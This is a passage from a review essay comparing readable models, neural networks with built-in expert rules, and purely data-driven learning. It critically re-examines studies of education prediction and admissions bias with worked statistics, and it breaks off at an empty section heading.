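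A practical example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for that. COMPAS is not a neural network; experts designed it. It is a black box only because the company keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

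All this would matter less if black boxes predicted much better, but Rudin denies that they generally do on tabular data with meaningful columns. *Stop Explaining* compares COMPAS with a model made of three short rules about age, sex and past offences, which is about as accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a readable model about as accurate as several far more complex ones.

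*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains such results starting from noise in the data. Two pupils with identical records can get different exam results because one slept badly. A very flexible model fits these chance differences in the training data and then does worse on new pupils, so analysts must use simpler kinds of model. Among those, many quite different models are about equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, so a large set of good models will usually include a simple one, though finding it may take a lot of computation.

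Rudin uses "simple" to mean a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such a model may include curved effects as well as straight lines. The argument depends on noise, so it does not extend to vision and language tasks with almost none, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Complex networks do far better than simple models on those tasks.

A large set of good models also helps with fairness. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that the set often contains models that satisfy a fairness constraint without losing accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that governments could require readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, because noise alone is enough to predict that simple, accurate models will exist. Rudin's 2018 proposal was more conditional and would forbid a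 black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable methods do on the same task.

Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research reaches a similar position because of the faults in medical data. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose. In the best-known case, a model learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients. Similarly, if a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, no model can learn from its records how dangerous the condition is without aspirin, and more records from the same hospital won't help. A doctor would notice the problem at once, but only if they could see what the model had learned.

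Caruana's preferred remedy is a *generalised additive model*, which computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here *b* is a constant and *k* is the number of features. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is body temperature, then *f*<sub>1</sub> is a curve showing how much each temperature adds to or subtracts from the risk. A doctor can look at the curve and change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for editing these curves with a mouse. One of the team's physicians used it on a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F, although a child at 96°F is in no more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F,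 suspecting that it reflected the timing of treatment by doctors.

In this approach, experts edit the model after training, so training can't undo their changes. But an edit that barely changes overall accuracy can still harm a small group. Wang and colleagues point out that changing the predicted risk for the oldest patients affects more women than men, because women live longer. Their tool therefore shows which patients each edit affects.

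Some researchers reject the premise that doctors need to understand the model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors have a duty to use whatever leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This conflicts with Rudin's proposed ban only where the opaque model leads to better outcomes, so much of the disagreement is about how often that happens. *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field, and describes a spectrum from models people can grasp as a whole to those with a few constraints, such as an output that must rise with a certain input. Some of the neural networks in the previous section would fall on that spectrum.

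### Let data and computation do the work

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), takes almost the opposite view of expert knowledge. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which always helps at first and which they find satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from people who relied on search and learning with far more computation.

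Chess programs that drew on human understanding of the game were outperformed by the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, methods based on words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones in the 1970s, and neural networks with even less built-in knowledge have since replaced those. Computer vision researchers have also discarded most hand-designed features, though Sutton notes that modern networks keep a few general assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

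Sutton argues that researchers mistakenly assume computing power is fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method so that extra computation helps it less. The essay also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so people should build in only the ability to discover.

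Applied to a school, the argument would be roughly that a rule about mastery might help a network that has the records of 300 pupils. With 300,000, the network could learn when pupils have mastered something, including exceptions the rule misses, and the rule would then be useless or a hindrance. But a school can't get more pupils by buying faster computers, and Sutton was writing about the progress of AI over decades, not about small datasets.

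Language models offer a way around that shortage because they can draw on what they have learned from other people's text. The admissions research described earlier still used experts' knowledge, written as a rubric in plain English, but nobody had to program the hard part, applying the rubric to an essay. Even Tran and colleagues concede that common sense has proved easier to learn from data than to write down in logic.

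Sources disagree on whether language models confirm the bitter lesson. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* restates Sutton's case for scaling with few reservations. Sutton has been more doubtful. The computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) quotes his remark in a September 2025 podcast that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn from what people have written. Rogers also asks why, if computation is the answer, models need ever more data and do worse on material unlike their training data.

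Tran and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the claim "scale is all you need" had not been confirmed, citing o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that could still fail at multiplication and planning. Language models have since improved so much that those failures are no longer good evidence against the claim. Marra and colleagues instead noted in November 2026 that the leading models themselves now use proof checkers and other symbolic tools, both to solve problems and to produce training material.

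Sutton counts Go as a victory for search and learning over human knowledge of the game, while Chiatti and colleagues count AlphaGo as neural-symbolic because the program has the rules built in. The two descriptions are compatible because the rules of Go are true by definition, unlike the advice of strong players. The claim that weak number skills in grade 3 lead to failure in grade 7 is more like that advice, so it is the kind of knowledge that Sutton expects learning from data to surpass.

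*The Bitter Lesson* is about performance and does not discuss fairness or interpretability. Its defenders could reply that a misleading cue from one school will stop being predictive once the data cover a thousand schools. Hooshyar and colleagues doubt that this works for language models. From patterns in text, such a model may learn that algebra is a branch of mathematics, that pupils often struggle with word problems, and that boys are more likely to excel in advanced courses. It learns all three in the same way and has no built-in means of telling the definition from the stereotype, so a tutor based on it might give girls easier problems. Rudin told AIhub that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for a large language model.

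### Distrust the experts' knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe questioned what everyone so far has assumed, that experts know things and that people can write them down. She had done years of fieldwork, beginning in 1986, in American laboratories that built expert systems. Her *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) describes how the builders talked about knowledge as a substance to extract from an expert's head. They relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched the expert at work.

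Forsythe objected that what people say they do often differs from what they do. Interviews also tend to miss much of what they know, because it is tacit or depends on their colleagues and workplace. The builders then fill the gaps with their own common sense, usually without noticing. Once the rules are running on a computer, users can't see whose judgement went into them or what the builders left out, so a contestable opinion looks like a fact about the domain.

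The knowledge-tracing model described earlier contains a mild example. A teacher who saw only the word "mastered" would not know that it meant two correct answers in a row, or that the researchers had chosen such a low threshold for practical reasons.

Forsythe's criticism applies to readable models as much as to neural-symbolic ones. When one physician flattens part of a temperature curve, another might have left it alone. Rudin gives a much worse example, though for another purpose. The Burgess model, an early system from 1928 for predicting parole violations, gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anybody could follow the arithmetic, but the scoring was still prejudiced.

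Critics of race-based medicine also argue that formulas that adjusted kidney or lung results for a patient's race treat a social category as biology, and that a doctor who uses the software sees only the adjusted number. Medical researchers have since published kidney equations that leave out race, including one that *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) cites.

Learning from data is not a safe alternative, because grades, diagnoses and admissions decisions are also experts' judgements. A network trained on them absorbs the same opinions, and people are less likely to notice. Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias more easily in a model they can read. Forsythe's work suggests that they also need to know who wrote a rule, what evidence the writer had, and who disagreed.

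### Results that would count against each view

Hooshyar and colleagues predict that a network with rules will rely less on misleading cues than a plain network trained on the same records. The best test uses new data in which the cue no longer goes with the outcome. If both networks lose the same amount of accuracy there, the rules have not reduced reliance on the cue. The case for scale is stronger if the plain network stops relying on the cue once it has more varied data, and weaker if it relies on the cue however much data it gets. Caruana's position would be weaker if doctors looked at a model's curves and failed to notice a cue that researchers had planted.

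Testing for gaps between social groups requires comparing results for each group. Hooshyar and colleagues expect encoded knowledge to compensate for the under-representation of some groups. Their claim would fail if recall or ABROCA, measured by group, showed gaps as wide as before, after ruling out chance differences. Finding more of the failing pupils would not be enough to support it, because the model would have improved on a rare outcome, possibly mostly for boys. Rudin's claim about fairness would fail if, in typical noisy datasets, no model met the fairness constraint without a real loss of accuracy. If gaps persisted as the data grew larger and more varied, that would be evidence against relying on scale.

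Accuracy is easy to measure, but the results are easy to misread. Rudin would be wrong about a given type of problem if black boxes were consistently more accurate than readable models that someone had seriously tried to optimise, by a margin that mattered to patients or pupils. If a readable model matched a neural-symbolic one in accuracy, there would be little reason to include the neural network. A gain from adding rules on a small dataset doesn't contradict Sutton, who expects built-in knowledge to help at first. The gain would count against *The Bitter Lesson* only if it persisted as data and computation increased.

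Any test of whether a model is understandable has to include the people who are supposed to benefit. If teachers or doctors who see a model's rules are no better at predicting its outputs or catching its mistakes than colleagues who see only the score, that counts against both the neural-symbolic and the readable approach. It would also count against both if a concept unit measured something other than the concept it is named after. Tests with people are rare. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that join symbols to neural networks and found few with human subjects.

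Whether the experts' knowledge is sound is the hardest question to settle. Forsythe's view would be less convincing if experts who worked separately wrote much the same rules, and if those rules also worked in other schools and hospitals. D'Avila Garcez's would be less convincing if training on good data failed to correct a false rule that researchers had put into a network, and Caruana's if doctors with an editing tool regularly changed curves that were already right. But if the recorded outcomes contain the same mistake as a rule, the data will appear to confirm the rule. Researchers then need a measure that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion, such as a direct measurement of how well a patient's kidneys filter blood.

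## Three studies from education: misleading cues and struggling pupils

Three studies led by Danial Hooshyar of Tallinn University compare neural networks that contain educational rules with networks that learn only from data. The first uses a maze game, the second a national mathematics test, and the third pupils' answers on a digital learning platform. In all three, the network with rules did better on most measures. Hooshyar's team credits the rules with helping the networks find more struggling pupils and rely less on misleading cues. In the first two studies, the networks with rules found between one extra low performer (in the game) and 15 extra out of 25 (in one of the mathematics predictions), and some of these gains could have other causes.

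### One player in a maze game

The earliest study used AutoThinking, the programming game described above. Hooshyar and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2023. The journal version, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge* by Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2024), has the same results. The data came from 427 people in Estonia, France, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa who played the third level. Each player's record held nine counts, such as how many loops, conditionals and arrows the player used, how often the mouse hit a wall and how much cheese it collected. The networks used these counts to predict whether the player's final score was high (364 players) or low (63).

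The network with rules was a KBANN network, and its three rules made a good score depend on programming concepts and skills. The main comparison was a plain network that learned from the counts alone. Because low scorers were scarce, two more plain networks also trained on artificial low scorers. One network's artificial cases came from SMOTE, which creates new cases between real ones, and the other's came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress cases and rebuild them.

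On players the networks had not seen, accuracy was 84.71% for the network with rules and 83.53% for the plain network. Recall (the share of low scorers correctly identified) was 81% and 75%. These percentages are precise enough to recover the player counts. A fifth of 427 is about 85, and 72 and 71 correct predictions out of 85 round to 84.71% and 83.53%. The recall figures fit 13 and 12 out of 16 low scorers, which leaves 59 correct predictions out of 69 high scorers for both networks. The precision figures (the share of flagged players who really were low scorers) also fit these counts, since 57% is 13 out of 23 and 54.55% is 12 out of 22.

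| Network | Low scorers found, of 16 | High scorers wrongly flagged, of 69 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rules | 13 | 10 | 84.71% |
| Plain | 12 | 10 | 83.53% |
| Plain, with SMOTE | 11 | 10 | 82.35% |
| Plain, with autoencoder | 11 | 9 | 83.53% |

With the rules, the network found one more low scorer. There were only 16 low scorers, so a network that finds 13 of them could have a true recall from about 57% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval), and a difference of one player is almost no evidence about which network is better. None of the four networks was much more accurate than a program that predicts a high score for everybody, which would have been correct for 69 of the 85 players, or 81%.

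Hooshyar and colleagues also examined which features the networks used. In the training data, the number of small pieces of cheese correlated far more strongly with the final score (0.887) than loops (0.164) or conditionals (0.107) did. But players can collect plenty of cheese by moving the mouse with arrows alone, without using any of the programming concepts the game is meant to teach. According to LIME, the post-hoc method, the plain network relied heavily on small cheese and ignored loops and functions.

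The plain network's mistakes support this. It missed four low scorers. The three that the study describes had collected 61, 67 and 70 small pieces of cheese, and the network predicted with complete confidence that each had a high score. LIME listed cheese as the main reason for each prediction. Adding artificial low scorers with SMOTE raised the correlation between small cheese and the score to 0.942.

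Whether cheese is a misleading cue depends on what the network is supposed to predict. The game awards points for using programming concepts, but also for moving through tiles that are not empty, so collecting cheese raises the score. Cheese is therefore a valid cue for predicting the score. It misleads only if a teacher takes "high score" to mean "understands programming", and then the fault is in the label, much as it was when medical costs stood in for medical need. A network that judged programming skill perfectly would even be less accurate in this test, because it would predict a low score for a player who had gathered a lot of cheese with arrows alone, and the test would count that as a mistake.

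The network with rules also relied on the number of big pieces of cheese, which had a correlation of 0.728 with the score in training. Besides the units for concepts and skills, the network had spare hidden units that no rule covered. Two of these affected the final prediction with a weight of 2.42 each, more than skills (2.00) or concepts (0.83), and their strongest input was the number of big pieces of cheese.

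Hooshyar and colleagues take the large weights on loops, conditionals and debugging as evidence that the network captured the causes of good performance. But they had given those connections high weights before training, so the high weights afterwards show only that training did not remove them. The result that skills mattered more than concepts did come from training, since the rules did not specify it. That could be a discovery, although it comes from one network and one set of players.

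The comparison also used different methods for the two kinds of network: LIME for the plain networks and extracted weights for the network with rules. A fairer check would use the same method for both. For example, researchers could shuffle the cheese counts among the test players and see how many more mistakes each network makes. The test set already provides a milder check, because the correlation between small cheese and the score was weaker there (0.632). If the plain network had depended on cheese much more than the network with rules, it should have done clearly worse on these players, but it made only one more mistake.

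### Estonian pupils from grade 3 to grade 7

In the second study, Hooshyar and colleagues predicted Estonian pupils' grade 7 mathematics results from an assessment four years earlier. In 2018, 453 pupils from 33 schools did tasks on a computer. They memorised 21 words in 90 seconds, searched for one word among 243, sorted photographs into groups and answered questions about why they studied. This gave 23 measures for each pupil, including gender. In 2022 the same pupils took the national test, which had 31 tasks on facts and procedures and 17 on concepts.

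The expert knowledge came from a psychological model of self-regulated learning. One rule made the test result depend on four factors: metacognition, cognition, motivation and what the pupil had learned during the assessment. Four more rules listed the measures that belong to each factor, and none of them included gender. The rules didn't specify how much each measure counted, so training had to determine that.

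Hooshyar and colleagues compared this KBANN network with six other methods, including a plain neural network. They defined "low performer" in two ways. One definition split the pupils at the average score, which gave two groups of similar size. The other counted only the lowest quarter, which gave 125 low performers out of 453. The reported percentages fit a test set of 91 pupils, so they too can be converted into numbers of pupils. A false alarm here is a pupil the network wrongly flags as a low performer.

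| What the networks predicted | Low performers in the test set | With rules: found / false alarms | Plain network: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge, split at the average | 41 | 29 / 19 | 27 / 19 |
| Conceptual knowledge, split at the average | 45 | 31 / 14 | 29 / 17 |
| Factual knowledge, lowest quarter | 25 | 17 / 7 | 8 / 5 |
| Conceptual knowledge, lowest quarter | 25 | 19 / 23 | 4 / 7 |

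For factual knowledge on the balanced data, the network with rules had the highest recall of all seven methods, 71%. But its AUC was only 66%, against 70% for logistic regression and for a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. Recall and AUC can favour different methods because every method turned its scores into decisions at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A model that gave struggling pupils a risk of 0.45 and everyone else less would rank the pupils perfectly but flag none of them.

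The Bayesian network was cautious in this way. It found 17 of the 41 low performers and raised 6 false alarms, while the network with rules found 29 and raised 19. With a lower threshold, the Bayesian network would have found more pupils and raised more false alarms. If the scores of low and high performers follow bell curves of equal width, its recall at any false positive rate (FPR) is roughly

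$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. With an AUC of 70% and 19 false alarms among 50 high performers, the formula gives a recall of 67%, or about 27 pupils. This reduces the advantage of the network with rules from twelve pupils to about two.

(Logistic regression would be the more familiar comparison, but its reported results are inconsistent. Accuracy always lies between the recall for low performers and the recall for high performers. The study gives those as 54% and 48%, yet reports an accuracy of 64%.)

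Hooshyar and colleagues defend the fixed threshold because it keeps studies comparable and stops researchers from arbitrarily favouring one group of pupils. A school would more likely choose a threshold based on how many pupils it can help. For a school with 48 places in a support programme, the useful comparison would be how many of the 48 pupils each method rates most at risk are actually low performers.

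The AUC figures also have a problem. In all four tests, the AUC of the network with rules equals the average of its recalls for low and high performers, to the nearest whole percent. For factual knowledge on the balanced data, the average of 70.7% and 62% is 66.4%, and the reported AUC is 66%. Only two of the 24 AUC figures for the six other methods match in this way.

An average like this is what comes out when someone computes AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of risk scores. The ROC curve then has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it is

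$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{recall}_{\text{low}} + \text{recall}_{\text{high}}}{2}$$

If so, the reported AUC for the network with rules is probably too low, because a full curve usually lies above these two straight lines. In that case, we can't tell from the study's AUC figures which method ranks pupils best, and the comparison may have been unfair to the network with rules.

### Finding the lowest quarter

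The rules appear to help more when low performers are scarce. For factual knowledge, the network with rules found 17 of the 25 pupils in the lowest quarter, while the plain network found 8 and raised only two fewer false alarms. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, found 4. Its AUC was 78%, almost the same as the 79% for the network with rules, so much of its poor recall came from the 0.5 risk threshold. Few pupils exceed that threshold when three quarters of them are in the other group, and the forest flagged only five.

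By the same rough formula, a model with the random forest's AUC would find about 11 of the 25 low performers if it raised seven false alarms, and one with the plain network's AUC of 76% would find about 10. The threshold therefore explains around half of the gap to the random forest and less of the gap to the plain network, which leaves a difference of six or seven pupils. This is the best evidence for rules in any of the three studies, though it comes from only those 25 pupils and one split of the data.

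The result for conceptual knowledge is less impressive than its recall suggests. The network with rules found 19 of 25 low performers but also wrongly flagged 23 other pupils, more than half of all those it flagged. A model with the plain network's AUC and as many false alarms would find about 15 low performers, according to the formula. The network with rules had an overall accuracy of 68%, lower than the 73% a school would get by predicting that nobody is in the lowest quarter. So many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to half an hour with a teacher, but less so if it leads to a lower track.

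Hooshyar and colleagues attribute the gains to the rules compensating for the shortage of low performers in the data. But the two networks also differed in other ways. The plain one had about 3,600 adjustable weights and only some 360 pupils to learn from, so it could easily memorise chance patterns in the training data. The network with rules was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising, while the description of the plain network includes no such step.

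Even without dropout, sorting 23 measures into four groups constrains a network, and Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that this constraint explains some of the benefit. A good control would be a network with the same structure but the measures assigned to groups at random. If it also identified 17 of the 25 pupils, that would suggest the result came from the constraint rather than the psychology behind the groups.

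### Gender as a cue

Hooshyar and colleagues analysed the plain network with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. On the balanced data, gender influenced predictions of factual knowledge more than any other feature, and being a boy raised the predicted result. In one example, the network wrongly predicted that a low performer would do well. Gender contributed most to that mistake, so the pupil was presumably a boy. Relying on gender in this way would tend to make the network miss boys who need help and wrongly flag girls who don't.

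Gender also ranked first in the logistic regression, and readable rules used it too. One rule that a program learned from the data predicts a high result for boys who have good attention, can pick out important information in a text and do not rate certain memory strategies too highly. It was right for all 16 training pupils it covered.

The network with rules relied less on gender in the same test, where gender was not among its ten most influential features. For conceptual knowledge in the lowest-quarter test, however, gender was one of the strongest inputs to the spare hidden unit and also fed into the unit for learnt knowledge. KBANN's extra connections add features that the rules omit, including gender. Hooshyar and colleagues interpreted only the network with rules on these data, because they considered the other methods too inaccurate to be worth explaining. They therefore did not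 compare how much each method relied on gender in the test where rules helped most.

The influence of the psychological factors also changed from one prediction task to another. When the network predicted whether pupils scored above or below average on factual knowledge, metacognition was the second most influential of the four factors. When the same network design was used to identify the lowest quarter of the same pupils on the same test, metacognition came last and cognition moved from last to first. Perhaps metacognition matters less for telling the weakest pupils from the rest, but the ranking could also vary from one training run to the next. Repeating the training from different random starting weights would show whether it does, and teachers should not plan lessons around the ranking until someone has done this.

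Better recall does not show that a network avoids misleading cues, either. The researchers randomly split one group of pupils into training and test sets. If gender is correlated with mathematics results in the training set, it will usually be correlated with them in the test set too, so a network that uses gender will appear to predict well. The stronger test described earlier would need a group of pupils in which this correlation is weaker or reversed, perhaps from other schools or another country.

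### Two right answers, three wrong answers

The third study, from April 2026, is about Responsible-DKT, the knowledge-tracing model described earlier. Hooshyar and colleagues used 21,471 answers from 167 sixth-grade pupils on Opiq, a learning platform widely used in Estonian schools. They counted an answer as wrong if its score was in the lowest quarter of all scores. They trained the model on data from 105 pupils and tested it on data from 30 others. They compared it with a version without rules and with an ordinary deep knowledge tracing network, varying the amount of training data and the length of the pupils' histories.

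Responsible-DKT had a higher AUC than the ordinary network in all twelve combinations, by 7 to 13 percentage points, with a maximum of 0.90. With all the training data and the longest histories, its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary network, and it found 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 49%. Its advantage was much more consistent than in the maze game.

Responsible-DKT did not beat the ordinary network on every measure, although the study's summary suggests that it did. With a tenth of the training data and only ten answers per pupil, it found 18% of the wrong answers, while the ordinary network found 47%. Its accuracy was also lower (78% against 84%), but its AUC was higher (0.80 against 0.73), so the fixed threshold of 0.5 probably put it at a disadvantage in this test. Even so, if the rules are meant to make up for scarce data, they should help most here, and a school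 that used the model as tested would have missed most of the wrong answers.

The thousands of test answers come from only 30 children, and answers from the same child resemble one another. For histories of ten answers, the reported error rates are consistent with a total of only 232 predictions. After training on all the data, Responsible-DKT got 36 of them wrong and the ordinary network got 43 wrong. Longer histories provide more predictions but no more pupils, and they give more weight to the few who practised a lot.

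The rules are crude, signalling mastery after two right answers in a row and non-mastery after three wrong ones. The seven practice opportunities mentioned earlier are the average number pupils needed to reach an 80% chance of success. Young (2024) reports that strong pupils needed about four and weaker pupils more than 13, mostly because the weaker pupils started out knowing less. Both groups improved at nearly the same rate, and *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali supports this finding with a large and diverse sample.

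Seven opportunities and two right answers do not directly contradict each other, because the first is how much practice a typical pupil needs and the second is how much evidence the model requires. A pupil who already knows fractions may get the first two questions right and need no practice. But two right answers are weak evidence. A pupil with an even chance of getting each of ten questions right has an 86% chance of getting two in a row right at some point, and the rule will then signal mastery of something she gets wrong half the time.

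Training can limit the damage by giving the rule a small weight. Hooshyar and colleagues found that predictions were about four times as sensitive to the non-mastery rule as to the mastery rule, and they suggest that researchers can use results like this to test theories of learning. A simpler explanation is that only a quarter of the answers counted as wrong, so three wrong answers are rarer and more informative than two right ones, whatever theory of learning is correct.

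### What the comparison without rules left out

The version of Responsible-DKT without rules drops a third component along with the two mastery rules, so the comparison does not show how much the mastery rules alone contribute. For each skill or quiz, this component averages the model's numerical records of the pupil's earlier attempts and uses the average in the next prediction. Hooshyar and colleagues list it among the symbolic rules, but it does not need an expert's view of when a pupil has mastered a skill. It is closer to an ordinary statistic, and older knowledge-tracing methods already used counts of past successes and failures.

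The averaged history may well be responsible for most of the gain. In the study's analysis, it was the most active of the three components and appeared most often, 284 times against 219 for the mastery rule and 49 for the non-mastery rule. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on it, but they attribute the better predictions to pedagogical rules. Testing two more versions of the model, one with only the averaged history and one with only the mastery rules, would show which of them produces the gain.

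The study also reports an "inconsistency" rate, the share of cases in which the predicted chance of success on a skill moves the wrong way, for example up after a wrong answer. With full histories, the rate was 36% for Responsible-DKT and 44% for the ordinary network. But the rules were written to produce the behaviour that scores well on this measure. A program that raised its prediction slightly after every right answer and lowered it after every wrong one would have a perfect score of zero, even if its predictions were useless. A drop after a right answer can also be sensible if the next quiz is harder.

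Responsible-DKT's predictions also changed more between attempts at the same skill, by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary network. Hooshyar and colleagues interpret the larger changes as greater responsiveness to what pupils do. They may be right, but we can judge whether the changes were justified only by checking how accurate the predictions were.

The breakdown of errors is more useful for this purpose. With full histories, Responsible-DKT mispredicted 14.4% of answers in the first third of a pupil's sequence, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary network. The two were nearly equal in the middle third, at 15.3% and 15.4%, and in the last third they mispredicted 13.5% and 15.0%. Most of the advantage comes early, when a tutoring program has the least data on a pupil and a wrong prediction can start her at the wrong level.

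Hooshyar and colleagues also suggest that the rules make the model less reliant on misleading cues, but they did not test this. They found that predictions depended mainly on two fraction skills and a handful of quizzes. That could reflect the importance of fractions in sixth grade or peculiarities of those quizzes.

### Groups of pupils and repeat studies

None of the three studies reports errors by gender, income or ethnicity. The Estonian researchers knew every pupil's gender and could have compared recall for boys and girls, but did not. Their network with rules found nine more low performers in factual knowledge, but all nine could have been girls, and the gap between boys and girls could have grown. The studies offer some evidence that rules help with class imbalance, but none that rules narrow gaps between groups. Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that the rules in Responsible-DKT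 contain no fairness constraints.

The test sets are in any case too small for a reliable comparison. If half of the 25 low performers in Estonia were boys, correctly identifying one more of them would raise recall for boys by about 8 percentage points. The Responsible-DKT study has 30 test pupils, too few for two groups of 20, the minimum size in the demographic audit of knowledge tracing described earlier. The researchers could run a better test on the Estonian data without new pupils by dividing the 453 children into five parts and using each part in turn as the test set. They would then have predictions for all 125 children in the lowest quarter.

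None of the three studies reports a replication by an independent team. Hooshyar and colleagues cite two related projects by other researchers. One predicted pupils' problem-solving strategies with a form of probabilistic logic, and the other added expert knowledge to a network for personalised learning. Both reported benefits, but they used different methods for different tasks, so they support the general idea but not these particular results. Hooshyar and colleagues call for tests on more datasets. For knowledge tracing, they also want comparisons with newer networks, because the ordinary network in their study follows a design from 2015.

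## Whether it narrows gaps between groups

The Estonian studies did not compare errors for boys and girls, so they don't show whether expert knowledge narrows gaps between groups. Two studies from 2026 did measure such gaps, with conflicting results. In university admissions, a model given the full text copied a bias against women, but a model given only experts' criteria did not. In knowledge tracing, a network with a theory of test difficulty built in was more accurate than the others, but its gap between poorer and better-off pupils was slightly wider. Some researchers address fairness more directly by writing it into the model as a rule.

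### A known bias in 1,112 applications

Researchers usually can't measure how much prejudice a model has copied from past decisions, because they have no unprejudiced decisions to compare it with. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Harvard and New York University, May 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to real data. The data came from 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, with most applicants getting between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the true ones, then added a random amount, averaging *b* points, to every man's score and subtracted a similar amount from every woman's. The largest *b* they tried, 2.5, raised the average man's score by five points relative to the average woman's.

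They trained models on the altered scores, using two descriptions of each applicant. One was a text embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers that a neural network produces from the applicant's documents to reflect their content. No one can name what any of these numbers means. The other was the 396 rubric features mentioned earlier, of which 335 came from transcripts (such as the grade in calculus II), 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Neither description listed the applicant's gender. The models used ridge regression, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of the features and discourages large weights.

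Leaving out gender did not hide it, because a model could infer it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. When the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other explicit cues with neutral wording before computing the embeddings, the AUC fell to 81.3%. With the rubric features, the AUC was 61.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### How a model inherits bias

To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers borrowed a method from economics. In a well-known American experiment, employers received identical job applications under different names, and "Emily" and "Greg" got more callbacks than "Lakisha" and "Jamal". Here, a language model wrote a male and a female version of each application by swapping names, pronouns, titles, family words and memberships such as sororities. A model's bias is the average difference between the scores it predicts for the two versions. The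 researchers proved that, for a model trained on the altered scores,

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b \times \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(\text{male version}) - \pi(\text{female version})\right]$$

The first term, bias<sub>0</sub>, is the bias the model would have shown if it had learned from the original scores. The factor 2*b* is the size of the advantage added for men, since their scores were raised by *b* points and women's were lowered by *b* points. In the brackets, π is the probability that an applicant is a man, given only the description the model receives, and 𝔼 is the average over applicants. The brackets therefore measure how much the description reveals about gender when only the gender cues change. If it reveals nothing, the term is zero and the model inherits none of the added bias, however large *b* is, while if it reveals gender completely, the model inherits all of it.

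For the embeddings, the term in brackets was 0.91, and bias<sub>0</sub> was about −0.64, a slight preference for women with a wide margin of error. At *b* = 1 the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points in favour of men. At *b* = 2.5 it gives 3.9 points, which would decide most cases in a pool where the typical range is seven points wide. The formula assumes that the model predicts the altered scores as well as its description allows, and that the advantage depends on gender alone. The measured bias followed the formula fairly closely.

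The researchers then imagined admitting the fifth of applicants with the highest predicted scores. With embeddings, the share of women admitted fell as *b* rose and was close to zero at *b* = 2.5. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men had replaced better qualified women. With the rubric features, the swapped versions got almost the same predictions at every value of *b*. The admitted classes were also more balanced and had higher original scores than those from any other method compared.

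One competing method removed everything in the embeddings that was correlated with gender. This pushes the share of women admitted towards their share of applicants, which is unfair to women if they are the stronger applicants, and it produced a weaker class. Another method averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees zero measured bias, but it admitted far fewer women than the rubric did. Averaging also removed a slight advantage that the model trained on embeddings had given women even with unaltered scores. That advantage probably arose because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings failed to capture.

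Giving the model both descriptions didn't help either. It predicted the altered scores better than the rubric model did, but the original scores worse, because it had learned some of the prejudice in the altered scores. An admissions office that compared the two models against its own past decisions would have wrongly chosen this one.

### Where the rubric gives less protection

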